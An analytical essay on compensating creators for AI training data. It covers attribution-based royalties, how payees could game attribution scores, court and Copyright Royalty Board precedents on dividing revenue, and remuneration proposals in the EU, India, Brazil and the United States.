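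The same framework can therefore support a royalty of 2.4% or 98%, depending mainly on whether the contract is meant to encourage new work. The higher figure assumes that scores are right on average, which is doubtful when several artists' scores have the wrong sign. It also doesn't apply to old recordings, which no royalty can improve. For new work, creators need to know how well the platform can measure their influence. Those who overestimate the precision put in too much effort, and those who underestimate it may leave. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend that platforms disclose their measured informativeness.

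Competition affects who gains from better measurement. Suppose two platforms want an exclusive licence for the same catalogue, and their scores have an informativeness of 0.5 and 0.3. In the model, the first platform wins the licence. If the second improves to 0.45, it still loses and earns nothing from the improvement, so Zhang and colleagues expect trailing platforms to invest too little. But their proof shows that total welfare doesn't rise until the second platform overtakes the first. Until then, the second platform's better offer only forces the first to pay the creator more, so creators have a reason to want a strong second platform even if they never sign with it.

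### Smoothing the scores

A royalty also gives creators a reason to manipulate their scores. Creators who report their own scores can gain by making them look steadier. For example, a creator could report scores of 40, 100 and 160 as 70, 100 and 130. The average is the same, so the creator earns as much as before, but the cost of risk falls by 75%. Zhang and colleagues prove that every contract with a fixed fee and a positive royalty rate rewards this. Adding random noise would hurt the creator, but inflating the average pays off unless someone checks the reports closely enough.

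Smoothing doesn't raise the platform's average bill, but it weakens the link between pay and contribution, which was the reason for having a royalty. A creator could openly get much the same result by selling the royalties to an investor for a steady income.

A statistical test can detect smoothing, but it needs about 50 billing periods, or more than four years of monthly payments, to catch a 30% reduction in spread with 95% probability. Zhang and colleagues prefer to have the platform or an independent body calculate the scores. If the platform does it, creators have to trust a party that can choose a favourable formula or, as Keating, Torp and colleagues found in *FU-AUTHOR* (2026), lower authors' measured share through ordinary fine-tuning.

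### Splitting and copying

Payees can also increase their share by posing as several contributors. *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) gives an example in which A and B supply data that is worth something only if a model trains on both, so each has a Shapley value of one half. A then divides its data between two accounts so that the model needs both of them as well as B's. Each of the three accounts now gets a third, and A collects two thirds. In a \$1 million pool, A gains about \$167,000 at B's expense without supplying anything new. With ten accounts, A would get 91% of the pool.

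This example proves that no scheme that pays every account its exact Shapley value can always prevent people from gaining by splitting. People can also gain by splitting under the Banzhaf value if the values are rescaled to fill the pool. Without rescaling, A's total stays at one half with two accounts and falls with three. But when A has two accounts, all three accounts in the pool have equal values, so rescaling again gives A two thirds.

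A creator can earn more by splitting its works across several names, even if all works are interchangeable. Suppose A and B supply two works each, and a model scores 50 with one work, 75 with two, 87.5 with three and 93.75 with four. Under the Shapley value, A and B each get half of the pool. If A registers its two works under separate names, its total share rises to 53.3%.

Lee, Tang and colleagues (2025) call this a shell company attack in *Faithful Group Shapley Value* and test it on the Shapley Royalty Share. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on 30 logo pictures from each of four brands, then split each brand's pictures into groups of 20 and 10 for Google and Sprite. The total shares for Google and Sprite rose substantially, and both brands received more than Vodafone for pictures generated from a prompt for a Vodafone logo.

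Lee and colleagues propose calculating a Shapley value for every work and paying each owner the sum for their works. In the example with four interchangeable works, each work earns a quarter of the pool, whatever name it is under. They prove that this is the only rule that satisfies a version of the Shapley axioms for groups and also keeps a payee's total the same when other payees regroup their works. The rule requires a lot of computing because it treats every work as a separate contributor. Their approximation reduces the computing, but the number of models to evaluate still grows slightly faster than the number of works.

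The rule also doesn't stop copying, which Lee and colleagues describe as an open problem. In the earlier example with three creators, A and B made near-duplicate work and had Shapley values of 30 each. If A uploads its work again under a second name, three near-duplicates share the same 60 points, so A's total rises to 40 and B's falls to 20. Leave-one-out wouldn't reward A for the copy, and C, who made distinct work, would lose everything by uploading a duplicate.

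Burnat and Davidson try to prevent copying by grouping works that look like copies or variants of one another. They keep a representative of each group, treat the group as a single contributor and then divide its payment among the accounts in it. They tested this on an artificial classification task with eight data providers, one of whom cheated. The figures are the cheater's pay as a multiple of honest pay:

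| Payment rule | Splitting into three accounts | Splitting and copying |
|---|---|---|
| Equal amount per account | 2.40 | 2.39 |
| Equal amount per item | 1.00 | 1.77 |
| Shapley value per account | 1.60 | 1.74 |
| Shapley value after grouping similar items | 1.61 | 0.96 |
| Shapley value if the true owners are known | 1.00 | 0.96 |

Grouping made copying unprofitable but did not address clean splits, where each account holds different works. Detecting those requires evidence of ownership, such as linked accounts, licence records or identity checks. Music royalties have some advantage here because the payer needs to know where to send the money. But a label can have genuine subsidiaries, and someone would have to decide which of them count as separate payees. Simpler payment rules have similar weaknesses. Paying an equal amount per account rewards splitting even more than the Shapley value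 does, and paying an equal amount per item rewards copying about as much.

Grouping can also fail. When Burnat and Davidson loosened the similarity threshold, grouping merged the works of honest providers and raised the gain from a clean split to 1.84. The right threshold also varied with the data. The defence worked at a similarity of 0.90 or higher for one set of images, but at 0.90 or lower for news articles. Music would be a hard case because many songs resemble each other for innocent reasons.

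Dividing a group's payment creates another opportunity to cheat. Suppose the platform groups near-duplicate works by A and B and splits their 60 points equally between accounts. A could upload copies from two more accounts and collect 45 points instead of 30. Dividing the points by the number of distinct works each person owns would prevent this, but the platform would first have to establish who owned the original.

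### Altering the works

*Adversarial Attacks on Data Attribution* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2024) showed that payees can also raise their scores by making small changes to their works. The study simulated the equal split from *Computational Copyright*, paying the same amount for each of the 100 training images that scored highest for a given test image. A dishonest payee supplied 100 of the 11,000 training images. One attack exploited the tendency of unusual items to get high scores. It altered each of the payee's images until an earlier version of the model became less confident about the correct label, which required only the ability to query that model.

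On handwritten digits, barely visible changes raised the payee's share from 0.98% to 6.31%. In a \$10 million pool, the payment would rise from \$98,000 to \$631,000. Across all the experiments, which included a small text generator, altered data earned between 1.9 and 6.4 times as much as the original. Random changes of the same size raised pay for images by at most about a third. The models were small, and a higher score doesn't prove that an image had more influence. An unusual image might also change a model more without improving it.

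More recently, *On the Fragility of Data Attribution When Learning Is Distributed* found that one participant in a jointly trained model could inflate its measured contribution without reducing accuracy or triggering standard checks. Better defences may be developed, but a lower royalty rate already reduces the reward for cheating. At 2.4%, the attack on the digits would earn about \$13,000 instead of \$533,000.

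### Uniform fees and distinctive creators

Fixed fees remove the reason to manipulate scores, but paying everyone the same fee can drive away the creators with the best alternatives. Suppose three creators could earn \$20,000, \$50,000 and \$200,000 without a licence. A uniform fee of \$60,000 would attract only the first two. A uniform fee of \$200,000 would attract all three but cost \$600,000 in total, whereas individually negotiated fees could cost as little as \$270,000.

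Zhang and colleagues argue that the creators who leave will tend to be the ones the platform most needs. They expect distinctive creators to have good alternatives, and they argue that a model can't reproduce a distinctive style by combining other people's work. The second point fits the three-creator example, in which only C was irreplaceable, but they assume the first without testing it. A distinctive but little-known musician may have poor alternatives and accept the uniform fee.

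They also claim that losing several distinctive creators together does more damage than the sum of the separate losses. Their proof gets this backwards for creators who complement each other. Suppose a reggae producer and a classical composer each add 20 points to a model, and having both adds another 10 because the model can combine their styles. Losing either one removes 30 points, so the separate losses add up to 60. Losing both removes only 50, because the 10 points from combining styles can be lost only once. The claim is true for creators who can replace each other, such as A and B. Losing either one removes nothing, but losing both removes 60 points. The case for paying distinctive creators more therefore depends on how much each one adds, not on compounding losses.

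Individual fees would keep distinctive creators but could leave others worse off. Under the uniform fee of \$60,000, the creator with the worst alternative gets \$40,000 more than the minimum that creator would accept. A platform that negotiated with each creator separately could keep most of that money.

Dai, Farboodi and colleagues (2026), in *Market Design for AI*, find a market failure that is especially severe for innovative creators, which they call an "originality penalty". They propose an intermediary that accounts for how creators affect one another and subsidises innovative work. In their model, AI companies also have a reason to want this intermediary, because as an AI system improves, people rely on it more, their work becomes more alike, and training on that work makes later systems worse.

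A European Parliament (2025) study is more favourable to uniform terms, finding that a compulsory licence with a royalty rate set by a public authority is the best realistic option under most of the assumptions it tests. Voluntary licensing alone risks high transaction costs and too little training data, because many rights holders may opt out. Under a compulsory licence, distinctive creators could not withdraw their existing work, but they might produce less new work if the authority set the rate too low.

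## Court and tribunal rulings on how exact a division must be

Public authorities that set royalty rates and courts that award an infringer's profits to a copyright owner have to name a figure even when the evidence is poor. American courts and tribunals have often accepted rough estimates for both purposes, but mostly in disputes between two parties or a few industry groups.

### An infringer's profits

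Section 504(b) of the U.S. Code's *Remedies for infringement* (2001) entitles a copyright owner to actual damages and to any of the infringer's profits "attributable to the infringement". The owner has to prove only the infringer's gross revenue. The infringer then has to prove its expenses and any profit that came from other factors. Under the Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction, *17.36 Copyright—Damages—Defendant’s Profits*, if the infringement produced the revenue only indirectly, the owner must first show a causal link between the two.

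If a court held that training on a work infringed copyright, the developer would be the party that needed attribution scores, to argue that most of its profit came from its engineers, its computers and other people's works. If the scores were too unstable to support that argument, the developer could have to pay more.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Sheldon v. Metro-Goldwyn Pictures Corp* (1940) is the leading case on how exact the division must be. MGM had negotiated for the film rights to the play *Dishonored Lady* for \$30,000. The talks failed, but MGM copied parts of the play in its film *Letty Lynton*. The trial court awarded the playwrights all of the net profits, \$587,604, because it felt bound by an earlier decision, although it thought that more than 25% would be unjust.

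MGM's experts put the play's contribution at 5% to 12% of receipts, and one of them finally said that the play had contributed nothing. The playwrights offered no rebuttal. The appeals court wanted an award that could not possibly be too small, so it chose 20% of the net profits, or about \$118,000. The Supreme Court upheld the award, requiring "not mathematical exactness but only a reasonable approximation".

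The award was about twice the percentage the experts most favoured, so an attribution estimate that might be wrong by a factor of two could be exact enough for such a case. But the appeals court chose a high figure to resolve doubts in the playwrights' favour, and only MGM stood to lose money from any error.

In two older cases that the Supreme Court discussed, the infringers had to give up all their profits because nobody could separate the copied material from the rest. One infringer had scattered another author's recipes through its own household books. A training set is more like those books than like the film *Letty Lynton*, where experts could discuss the stars' drawing power. The Supreme Court read these cases as allowing a division of profits whenever the evidence provides a fair basis for one. A developer would therefore need some credible evidence of what other factors contributed,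 but not an exact share for every work.

### Actual gains and the choice of comparison

*Sheldon* also quotes a patent ruling that bears on whether to value the deployed model or an average over possible models: "The infringer is liable for actual, not for possible gains." This favours the deployed model, since the actual gains came from its customers. It is harder to settle which model to compare it with, because the model trained without the work never existed and would also have depended on a random seed.

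Suppose models trained with a work score 90 on average, models trained without it score 89.9, and the deployed model scores 92. Subtracting 89.9 from 92 would credit the work with 2.1 points, but 2 of those points come from the developer's lucky random seed. The owner of every other work could claim the same 2 points. Holding the seed fixed and removing only the work, as Ilyas and Engstrom do, avoids this mistake.

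In the same patent ruling, the court compared the infringer's gains with what the infringer would have earned by "using other means then open to the public". That comparison could matter a great deal for near-duplicates. In the three-creator example, A's leave-one-out value is zero because the model can learn the same material from B. If B's work is in the public domain, the developer could argue that it gained nothing by copying A's. If B's work is also under copyright and the developer had no licence for it, the developer was not free to use it instead, but the patent rule still does not determine how A and B should share the credit.

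### Whether there was harm, and how much

American courts have long required stronger proof that a wrong caused harm than proof of the amount. In *Story Parchment v. Paterson Parchment Paper* (1931), a case about price-cutting to destroy a competitor, the Supreme Court held that uncertainty about the amount does not prevent an award of damages if the wrong definitely caused the harm. In *Bigelow v. RKO Radio Pictures* (1946), it let a jury estimate a cinema's losses from relevant data, though not by guesswork. It reasoned that a wrongdoer should bear the risk of uncertainty that its own conduct created.

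Seed noise can create uncertainty about how much a creator contributed or about whether they contributed at all. If a large catalogue has an average share of 2% and a between-run error of 1 percentage point, the main dispute is about the amount. But in the earlier example of an artist whose removal lowers a model's score by 0.1 points, the error in one comparison was about 1.4 points. If positive and negative effects were equally plausible beforehand, a measured effect of 0.1 would mean only a 53% chance that the artist had helped. That barely meets the usual civil standard of "more likely than not", and another seed could easily reverse the result.

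The artist might have better evidence of harm than an attribution score. Actual damages can include a lost licence fee, which depends on what the developer should have paid for permission, not on how the work changed the model. An owner can also choose statutory damages, which require no division of profits. The authors' settlement with Anthropic avoided such a division by paying a flat amount per work.

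### Attribution scores as expert evidence

A party that wants to use attribution scores in an American federal court would normally call an expert to explain them. Under Federal Rule of Evidence 702, the party must persuade the judge that the testimony will help the judge or jury, rests on sufficient facts or data, uses reliable methods, and applies them reliably to the case. The judge must find each of these more likely than not. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts changes to the federal evidence rules, explains that a 2023 amendment wrote this standard into the rule because many courts had been treating reliability as a question of how much weight to give the evidence rather than whether to admit it.

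In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1993), the Supreme Court suggested several factors for judging a scientific method: whether it can be and has been tested, whether it has been peer reviewed, its known or potential error rate, whether any standards control its use, and whether scientists in the field generally accept it. A method does not have to satisfy every factor.

An attribution score is testable if it predicts how a model would behave without a work, because researchers can retrain the model without that work and check. A similarity score makes no such prediction, so an expert could use it only to show that two songs are alike. The retraining studies did not test a frontier model, so even a testable method might not have been tested on the model in dispute.

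The error rate is harder to establish. An attribution score can be wrong by any amount, unlike a fingerprint examiner's conclusion, which is either right or wrong. Repeated training runs would at least show how much the score changes with the seed. For a share of 2% with a standard error of 1 percentage point, an expert could honestly report a 95% range of about 0% to 4%, but this would not help a jury much. Averaging 16 runs would narrow the range to about 1.5% to 2.5%, if the average over runs were the right quantity to measure and the method had no other errors.

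Scores are weaker on standards and general acceptance. There is no agreed utility function, and Schoenegger and Roth found that methods from different families mostly give conflicting results. Rule 702 does not require experts to agree, so a judge could admit two contradictory scores and let the jury choose between them. Each expert would still have to justify using their method for the particular question. For example, an expert who measured the effect of one extra training step would have to explain why that measurement is evidence about a model trained without the work.

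Reliable application requires more than evidence that a method worked in other settings. A method that worked on a 14-million-parameter model might not work on a commercial one, and a formula for SGD might fail on a model trained with Adam. Reproducing a score from the training log would confirm only that the arithmetic was correct for one run.

On current evidence, a judge would have good reason to exclude a percentage from one run if the expert presented it as a precise measure of a catalogue's contribution. A range from repeated runs, supported by retraining tests on a similar model, would be much more likely to be admitted. A judge might also admit a more modest conclusion, such as that one large catalogue contributed more than another, even if neither share could be measured precisely.

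### The stalled rule for AI evidence

Rule 702 already covers AI output that a testifying expert relies on. The proposed Rule 707 would cover output that a party presents without an expert, such as a list of scores printed by a platform employee who doesn't know how the program works. The Advisory Committee's example of AI evidence, a machine-learning program that compares two works of art for similarity, is close to this subject.

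The committee voted 8 to 1 in May 2025 to publish the proposal for comment, with the Justice Department dissenting, according to Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. In May 2026, after mixed comments, the committee revised the draft but decided not to advance it. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that the rule could not take effect for more than three years. The committee planned to consult technology experts in the autumn, and LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* describes an October symposium on whether the rule is needed. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are "inching toward mothballing" the project.

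The law professor Jeffrey Bellin argues that the delay leaves a gap for non-expert witnesses, in an abstract quoted in *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (Solum, 2026). This gap matters less in a serious royalty dispute, where both sides would probably hire experts.

The revised draft is still a useful guide to what judges might ask. It would ordinarily require an expert even under Rule 707, and its accompanying note tells judges to consider:

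- whether anyone has validated the system in circumstances similar to the case;
- what records the system keeps, and whether someone can reproduce or audit its output;
- whether independent evaluators have tested it and had access to it;
- whether the opposing party has received enough information about how and why it works.

An outside expert who used a small substitute model because the developer kept its architecture secret would have difficulty with the first point, as would a developer that deleted its checkpoints and training logs with the second. The note allows for systems that nobody can fully explain if validation studies establish a low error rate. That would help attribution methods only if the studies measured the size of the scores as well as their order.

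### Shapley values in music rate-setting

The closest precedent for dividing royalties by Shapley value comes from the Copyright Royalty Board, whose three judges set rates for compulsory licences and distribute some of the money. In 2015 they had to divide a remaining \$1 million of cable television royalties between two claimants. According to the Cato Institute's *Shapley Analysis*, an article critical of the method, the judges called the Shapley value "the optimal measure" of relative value. Neither claimant had proposed it or supplied the evidence to calculate it.

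Economists then used Shapley models in a much larger dispute, Phonorecords III, over streaming royalties for 2018 to 2022. Music publishers and songwriters disagreed with Amazon, Google, Pandora and Spotify about what the services should pay for a song's notes and lyrics, as opposed to the recording. Gans (2019) discloses that he testified for the publishers' association. Richard Watt also testified for the copyright owners, and Leslie Marx for Spotify.

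All three used Shapley values but disagreed about who the players were. According to the Cato Institute's article, they differed over whether to treat the copyright holders as one player, as one record label and one publisher, or as several of each. Marx combined all the interactive streaming services into one player to offset the market power of the copyright holders. She also wanted to include other ways of distributing music, while Watt thought the model should account for those differently.

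A simplified example shows how much these choices matter. Suppose streaming earns \$100 if every rights holder takes part and at least one service does. The Shapley values are:

| Players in the model | Rights holders' total | Services' total |
|---|---|---|
| One rights holder, one service | \$50 | \$50 |
| One rights holder, two competing services | \$67 | \$33 |
| A label and a publisher, one service | \$67 | \$33 |
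| A label and a publisher, two competing services | \$83 | \$17 |

The second row has the same structure as an example Gans gave the judges, with one left-hand glove and two right-hand gloves. Merging the two services, as Marx did with the real services, raises their total from \$33 to \$50. The experts' actual models were more detailed but required the same kind of choice.

The Cato Institute's article gives another example, in which a painter, a decorator and a furniture maker can add \$120 to the value of an apartment. Each gets \$40 if all three are necessary, and \$30 if the job also needs an estate agent. The article then adds two more painters, so that any one of the three could do the painting alone. It gives each painter \$10 and everyone else \$30, but the correct Shapley values are \$2 and \$38, which strengthens the article's point about sensitivity.

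### What the judges adopted and what the appeals court said

In the Copyright Royalty Board's *Determination of Royalty Rates and Terms for Making and Distributing Phonorecords* (2019), two of the three judges approved a rate that rose to 15.1% of a service's revenue by 2022. Services would pay the greater of that amount and a percentage of what they paid the record labels. On appeal, the D.C. Circuit said in *Johnson v. Copyright Royalty Board* (2020) that the Board relied primarily on the Shapley analyses when it set the rates.

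The court sent part of the decision back because the Board had not given adequate notice of the new rate structure, properly explained why it rejected an earlier settlement as a benchmark, or identified its authority for redefining an important term after its initial decision. None of these faults concerned the precision of the Shapley values. The Cato Institute's article reports that the court found the Board's approach to those values "well within the Board's discretion". The Board relied on Shapley analysis again in its *Determination of Royalty Rates and Terms for Making and Distributing Phonorecords* (2023).

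This supports using Shapley values in a royalty system, but less strongly than it appears to. Nearly every party had hired an economist who praised the method or at least tolerated it, so nobody seriously challenged its reliability. The appeals court was also deciding whether the Board had acted lawfully and explained its decision, not whether its figures were right.

The legal standard has also changed since then. In Phonorecords III, the judges had to consider a fair return for copyright owners and the relative contributions of owners and services, a standard that suits the Shapley value fairly well. For proceedings that began after October 2018, Congress told the judges to estimate what a willing buyer and a willing seller would have agreed on.

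Economists have continued to use Shapley models for such questions. In 2019, Robert Willig told the judges that the models were appropriate for estimating rates in a hypothetical market. According to the Cato Institute's article, however, they do not describe any real market. In the glove example, the Shapley value pays both sellers of right-hand gloves, whereas in a market one would make the sale and the other would earn nothing.

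This is a good objection to using the Shapley value to predict prices, but a weaker one if the parties chose the rule because they consider it fair. The judges also have some room to approximate. In a case about webcasting rates, the D.C. Circuit (2023) repeated that the hypothetical market need not "achieve metaphysical perfection".

The Board could set only the publishers' rate, so record labels remained free to charge the services more than their own Shapley value. The Board predicted that the labels would accept less so that the streaming industry could survive and grow, but it could not make them. An AI royalty pool that covered only some contributors would have a similar problem, because a share calculated on the assumption that everyone receives their Shapley value might no longer be fair if some contributors negotiate separately.

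### Surveys and regressions for cable royalties

Cable royalties are a closer match to an AI pool in one respect, because the total is already known and the judges only have to divide it. Cable operators pay into a fund for the right to retransmit distant stations' programmes. The Copyright Royalty Board's *Distribution of Cable Royalty Funds* (2019) allocated the money for 2010 to 2013 among broad categories of claimants, such as sports leagues, film and series producers, and public television. The parties relied heavily on surveys and regressions.

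The surveys ask cable executives to divide a fixed budget among the types of programme they carried. If one executive would spend 50% on sports and another 30%, and their cable systems are weighted equally, sports gets 40%. The answers reflect what executives say they value, which may differ from what they would pay.

Regressions instead use what cable operators did to estimate how much more they paid when they carried more of each type of programme, after allowing for other differences between operators. Suppose an extra hour of sport goes with \$5 more in payments and an extra hour of film with 50 cents more. If the operators carried 1,000 hours of sport and 6,000 hours of film, the estimated values are \$5,000 and \$3,000, so sport gets 62.5% and film 37.5%.

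A regression has a margin of error, just as an attribution score does, and its results can change with the variables the economist includes. But cable operators carried different mixtures of programmes, so economists could compare many real cases. An AI developer usually deploys one model trained on one mixture of data, so getting comparable evidence requires training models on other mixtures, as researchers do for the linear datamodeling score.

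### A few groups and thousands of payees

Phonorecords III required a five-week evidentiary hearing, which may be reasonable when the result determines what the largest streaming services pay all music publishers. But if 10,000 creators shared a \$10 million AI pool, the average payment would be \$1,000, and hardly anyone could afford an expert to dispute it. Delay would also be a problem. The Board published its allocation of the 2010 to 2013 cable money in 2019, and an AI company would replace its model many times in such a period.

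An error in the Board's rate is like an error in the size of a pool. It affects all publishers in roughly the same proportion, and services can still divide the money among songs by counting plays. A rate-setting model with four players needs values for only 16 combinations, which economists calculate from data and assumptions about the market. They can disagree about those assumptions, but the model's result does not vary with a random seed from one run to the next.

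The *Sheldon* approach to doubt does not work for a shared pool either. Suppose 50 payees each have an estimated share of 2% and a generous upper estimate of 4%. Giving every payee the benefit of the doubt would require 200% of the pool. There may also be no wrongdoer to bear the cost, because the developer has paid for a licence and the creators are dividing money that belongs to all of them.

Dividing the money in two stages, as the cable system does, may be more practical. That system first divides the money among broad categories, then lets the claimants in each category settle their own shares or return to the judges. An AI pool could use influence to divide money among a few large groups, then pay within each group by the number of works or another simple rule. With only six groups, a tribunal could ask for small substitute models, one trained on each combination of groups. The \$10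 million pool could cover the cost even if each run were repeated with a second seed.

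## Remuneration laws and proposals for AI training

A legislature can make developers pay for training data without deciding how much each work contributed to a model. The EU's existing rules on authors' pay and the official proposals from India, Brazil and the United States either leave influence out of the payment calculation or make it optional. Academics have suggested basing payment on other measures, including creators' lost profits and the value of a whole group's data.

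### European rules on authors' pay

Article 18 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive entitles authors and performers to "appropriate and proportionate" remuneration when they license or transfer their exclusive rights. Under recital 73, which guides interpretation of the article, pay should be proportionate to the actual or potential economic value of those rights. It should also take into account the author's contribution to the overall work and other circumstances, such as market practice and how the work is actually exploited.

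These criteria allow attribution scores but don't require them. The right to train on a song is worth roughly what a developer would pay for it, and a negotiator can estimate that from comparable licences. The song's measured influence is at most one piece of evidence about the price. The reference to an author's contribution sounds closer to influence-based pay, but it fits a film or an album with several authors better than a model trained on millions of separate works.

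Under Recital 73, a lump sum can be proportionate but should not be the general rule. This is in tension with Zhang and colleagues' advice to pay fixed fees to creators whose influence a platform can't measure precisely. A contract could instead tie pay to something easier to observe, such as revenue. If a developer paid a songwriter 0.001% of its annual revenue from a model, the songwriter would get \$500 in a year with \$50 million of revenue and \$5,000 in a year with \$500 million. Pay would then depend on the exploitation of the model, without anyone having to calculate an influence score.

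Article 18 doesn't mention AI, but a composer who licenses her songs for training appears to be covered. Many other creators are not, or not directly:

- Article 4 of the directive lets developers copy lawfully accessible works for text and data mining unless the rights holders have opted out. If this exception covers the training, there is no licence and therefore no pay under Article 18.
- A record company is neither an author nor a performer, so its own licence to a developer falls outside the article. The musician's claim concerns the contract with the record company.
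- The directive excludes authors of computer programs from this protection.

Under recital 72, creators don't need protection when the other party is an end user that doesn't exploit the work itself. A developer might also argue that it is only an end user, but that seems a poor description of a company that sells access to a model.

A separate directive from 2014 covers collecting societies, which license many owners' rights together and pass on the money. They must distribute it regularly, diligently and accurately, normally within nine months of the end of the financial year in which they collected it. This duty covers revenue from AI licences. The directive doesn't prescribe a formula for dividing the money, and a society's members approve its general distribution policy. A society could accurately split an AI licence fee by last year's radio plays, even if radio plays were a poor guide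 to influence. Its members could choose attribution scores instead, but the nine-month deadline would leave little time for repeated training runs and disputes about methods.

In March 2026 the European Parliament adopted a resolution on copyright and generative AI by 460 votes to 71, with 88 abstentions. According to the Parliament's official summary, *Copyright and generative artificial intelligence*, current law is insufficient for licensing protected material to AI developers, and a supplementary legal framework should clarify the rules. In its reply, the European Commission (2026) lists voluntary licensing, more transparency and fair remuneration among the resolution's aims. The Parliament's 2025 study had favoured a compulsory licence. The resolution is not legislation, so the duties of 2014 and 2019 remain unchanged.

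### Mandatory payment in India and Brazil

India's government is considering a compulsory licence that would let developers train AI on all lawfully accessed copyrighted works. A committee of the Department for Promotion of Industry and Internal Trade recommended it in December 2025 (LiveLaw, *Centre Proposes Mandatory Blanket Licence for AI Training on Copyrighted Works*). Owners could not refuse, but developers would owe them statutory royalties. A new body, the Copyright Royalties Collective for AI Training (CRCAT), would collect the money (BananaIP, *Gen AI, Copyrights, and Hybrid Licensing in India*). In its working paper, the committee favours royalties set as a percentage of revenue, which developers would pay only after a commercial launch (Free Press Journal, *DPIIT Releases Draft Policy On AI Copyright, Proposes Hybrid Licensing Model*, 2025).

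A percentage of revenue can be collected using financial accounts, without attribution scores, and the rule for dividing the money could be as simple as an amount per registered work. The Takshashila Institution's *Takshashila Policy Advisory* (2026) objects to letting a single government-mandated body set both the royalty rate and the split, on the grounds that markets should discover prices. This objection is stronger for the rate than for the split. A developer and a newspaper can bargain over the newspaper's archive, and the price they agree on is useful evidence of what such archives are worth. But nobody will bargain over each of several million songs, so somebody has to divide that money by a formula, whether or not the licence is voluntary.

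The institution also worries that the money may never reach creators. It cites a labour welfare fund with ₹5,200 crore (52 billion rupees) that officials collected but failed to pay out. Better attribution wouldn't help CRCAT pay a songwriter it couldn't find.

The government expected to publish a second working paper about two months after the first and then amend the Copyright Act, according to a news report carried by LexisNexis. *An AI Tax in the Name of Copyright?* (Scaria, May 2026) still mentioned the release of only the first.

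Brazil's Senate passed an AI bill, PL 2338/2023, in December 2024 and sent it to the Chamber of Deputies. Under the Senate's text, a developer that uses protected works in training must pay the rights holders, who can negotiate individually or collectively. The payment must be reasonable and proportionate, and should reflect factors such as the developer's size and how much the AI's output competes with the original works. The bill therefore ties payment more closely to market harm than to a work's influence on the model. It sets no percentage and no formula for dividing a collective payment.

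### American proposals that leave the price to bargaining

The US Copyright Office published a report on AI training in May 2025, which is still labelled a pre-publication version. *Involuntary Credit* (Brinsa, 2026) summarises the report as concluding that voluntary licensing may work in some contexts but not necessarily for every kind of training data. The Office preferred to let the market develop before the government intervened. If particular markets fail, it suggested considering extended collective licensing, in which a society can license the works of non-members unless they opt out. Under either arrangement, the developer pays, and the contract determines what the payment is calculated from, how it is divided, and whether attribution plays any part.

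*Copyright, Learnright, and Fair Use* proposes an exclusive right to license works for training, and would also leave revenue sharing to the market. One concern is that artists with a distinctive style may find their new work nearly impossible to sell when a generator can produce cheap substitutes. An exclusive right would let these artists refuse to license their work, which the Indian scheme would not. It would also give developers a reason to pay them more than artists who are easy to replace. This resembles leave-one-out, with bargaining in place of retraining, so if many catalogues were near-duplicates, their price could fall towards zero.

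The Foundation for American Innovation's *When Fair Use Fails* (2025) proposes a narrower licence that would apply only if the content is demonstrably valuable for training, its producer is likely to restrict or withdraw it without payment, and voluntary licensing has failed. Measured influence would help to decide who qualifies, which is easier than calculating shares, especially if the test concerns a whole type of content. For example, a developer could train small models with and without local news and check whether the difference was larger than the variation between seeds. The second condition depends on how the producer would behave, which no attribution method can predict.

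### Gans's proposal to pay for lost profits

Joshua Gans, the economist who testified for the music publishers in Phonorecords III, proposes compensating creators for their losses from AI. His essay *Permission to Learn* appeared in the *Network Law Review* on 28 October 2026. As Brinsa describes the proposal, developers could train on anything without permission. After deployment, creators whose losses exceeded a threshold could recover their lost profits. They could no longer claim statutory damages, the fixed sums per work that courts can award without proof of loss, for the training copies. Gans accepts that this remedy would need new legislation.

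An earlier essay by Gans, *How should we deal with copyright and AI?*, defines a creator's lost profits as the profits they would have made if the AI had not existed, minus their current profits. Suppose a novelist would have made a profit of \$50,000 this year without AI but makes \$38,000, a loss of \$12,000. With a threshold of \$10,000, she would receive the whole \$12,000, because creators whose losses exceed the threshold are compensated for the full loss. If she had lost \$9,000, she would receive nothing.

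Gans argues that ordinary copyright works well for a model trained on a small amount of content, because the owner can find out about the use and negotiate. For a large model, each piece of content has little value, and nobody can tell beforehand whether its use will harm the owner. His formal paper, *Copyright Policy Options for Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Gans, 2026), assumes that transaction costs make negotiation impossible in this case. It finds that compensation after the event can produce higher expected social welfare than either full copyright or none, because developers can train freely while creators keep their incentive to produce new work.

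The proposal avoids most of the problems with attribution scores. Its definition compares a world with the AI to a world without it, not a model trained with the novelist's books to one trained without them. She could recover her losses even if the training set were so large that her books had almost no influence on the model. Training with another random seed would produce a slightly different model, but she would probably lose much the same customers to it.

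### A world without AI

Calculating lost profits also requires estimating what the novelist would have earned in a world without AI, which Brinsa calls "a world that never happened". Her sales may have fallen because her last book was weak, readers had less money or her genre went out of fashion. An economist has to separate these causes from the effect of AI.

Suppose AI reduces every novelist's income by 20%, while other causes make each novelist's income vary from year to year with a standard deviation of 40%. If that variation follows a bell curve, a novelist's income would fall by at least 20% in about 31% of years even without AI, so her own accounts are weak evidence that AI reduced her income. For 1,000 novelists together, the uncertainty in the average would be only about 1.3 percentage points if the other causes were independent, and the 20% fall would be obvious. The effect of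 a recession that hit all of them would not average out, but an economist could compare them with writers in fields that AI had barely affected. Lost income, like influence, is much easier to measure for a large group than for one person.

The threshold makes individual errors more expensive. If the novelist's true loss is \$9,000 and the estimate has a standard error of \$5,000, the estimate has a 42% chance of exceeding \$10,000, in which case she will collect money she isn't owed. A novelist with a true loss of \$11,000 has the same chance of getting nothing. A deductible, under which the developer pays only the part of the loss above \$10,000, would remove the jump in payment at the threshold but leave part of every successful claimant's loss uncompensated.

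Gans's definition also becomes difficult to apply once several companies offer similar models. If three interchangeable services took the novelist's readers, removing any one of them would not restore her sales, because readers would use the other two. Each company could therefore argue that it caused no loss. Near-duplicate creators can lose their pay under leave-one-out for the same reason. A Shapley division would charge each company \$4,000 of the \$12,000, but the law would have to adopt that rule or a similar one.

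Gans concedes that nobody can measure lost profits perfectly, and asks whether a system could at least identify and compensate the worst cases. It probably could, since a stock illustrator whose income falls by 90% in the year after a new image generator appears has a far stronger claim than the average novelist. But compensating only the worst cases would leave out the smaller losses, which could add up to more than the large ones.

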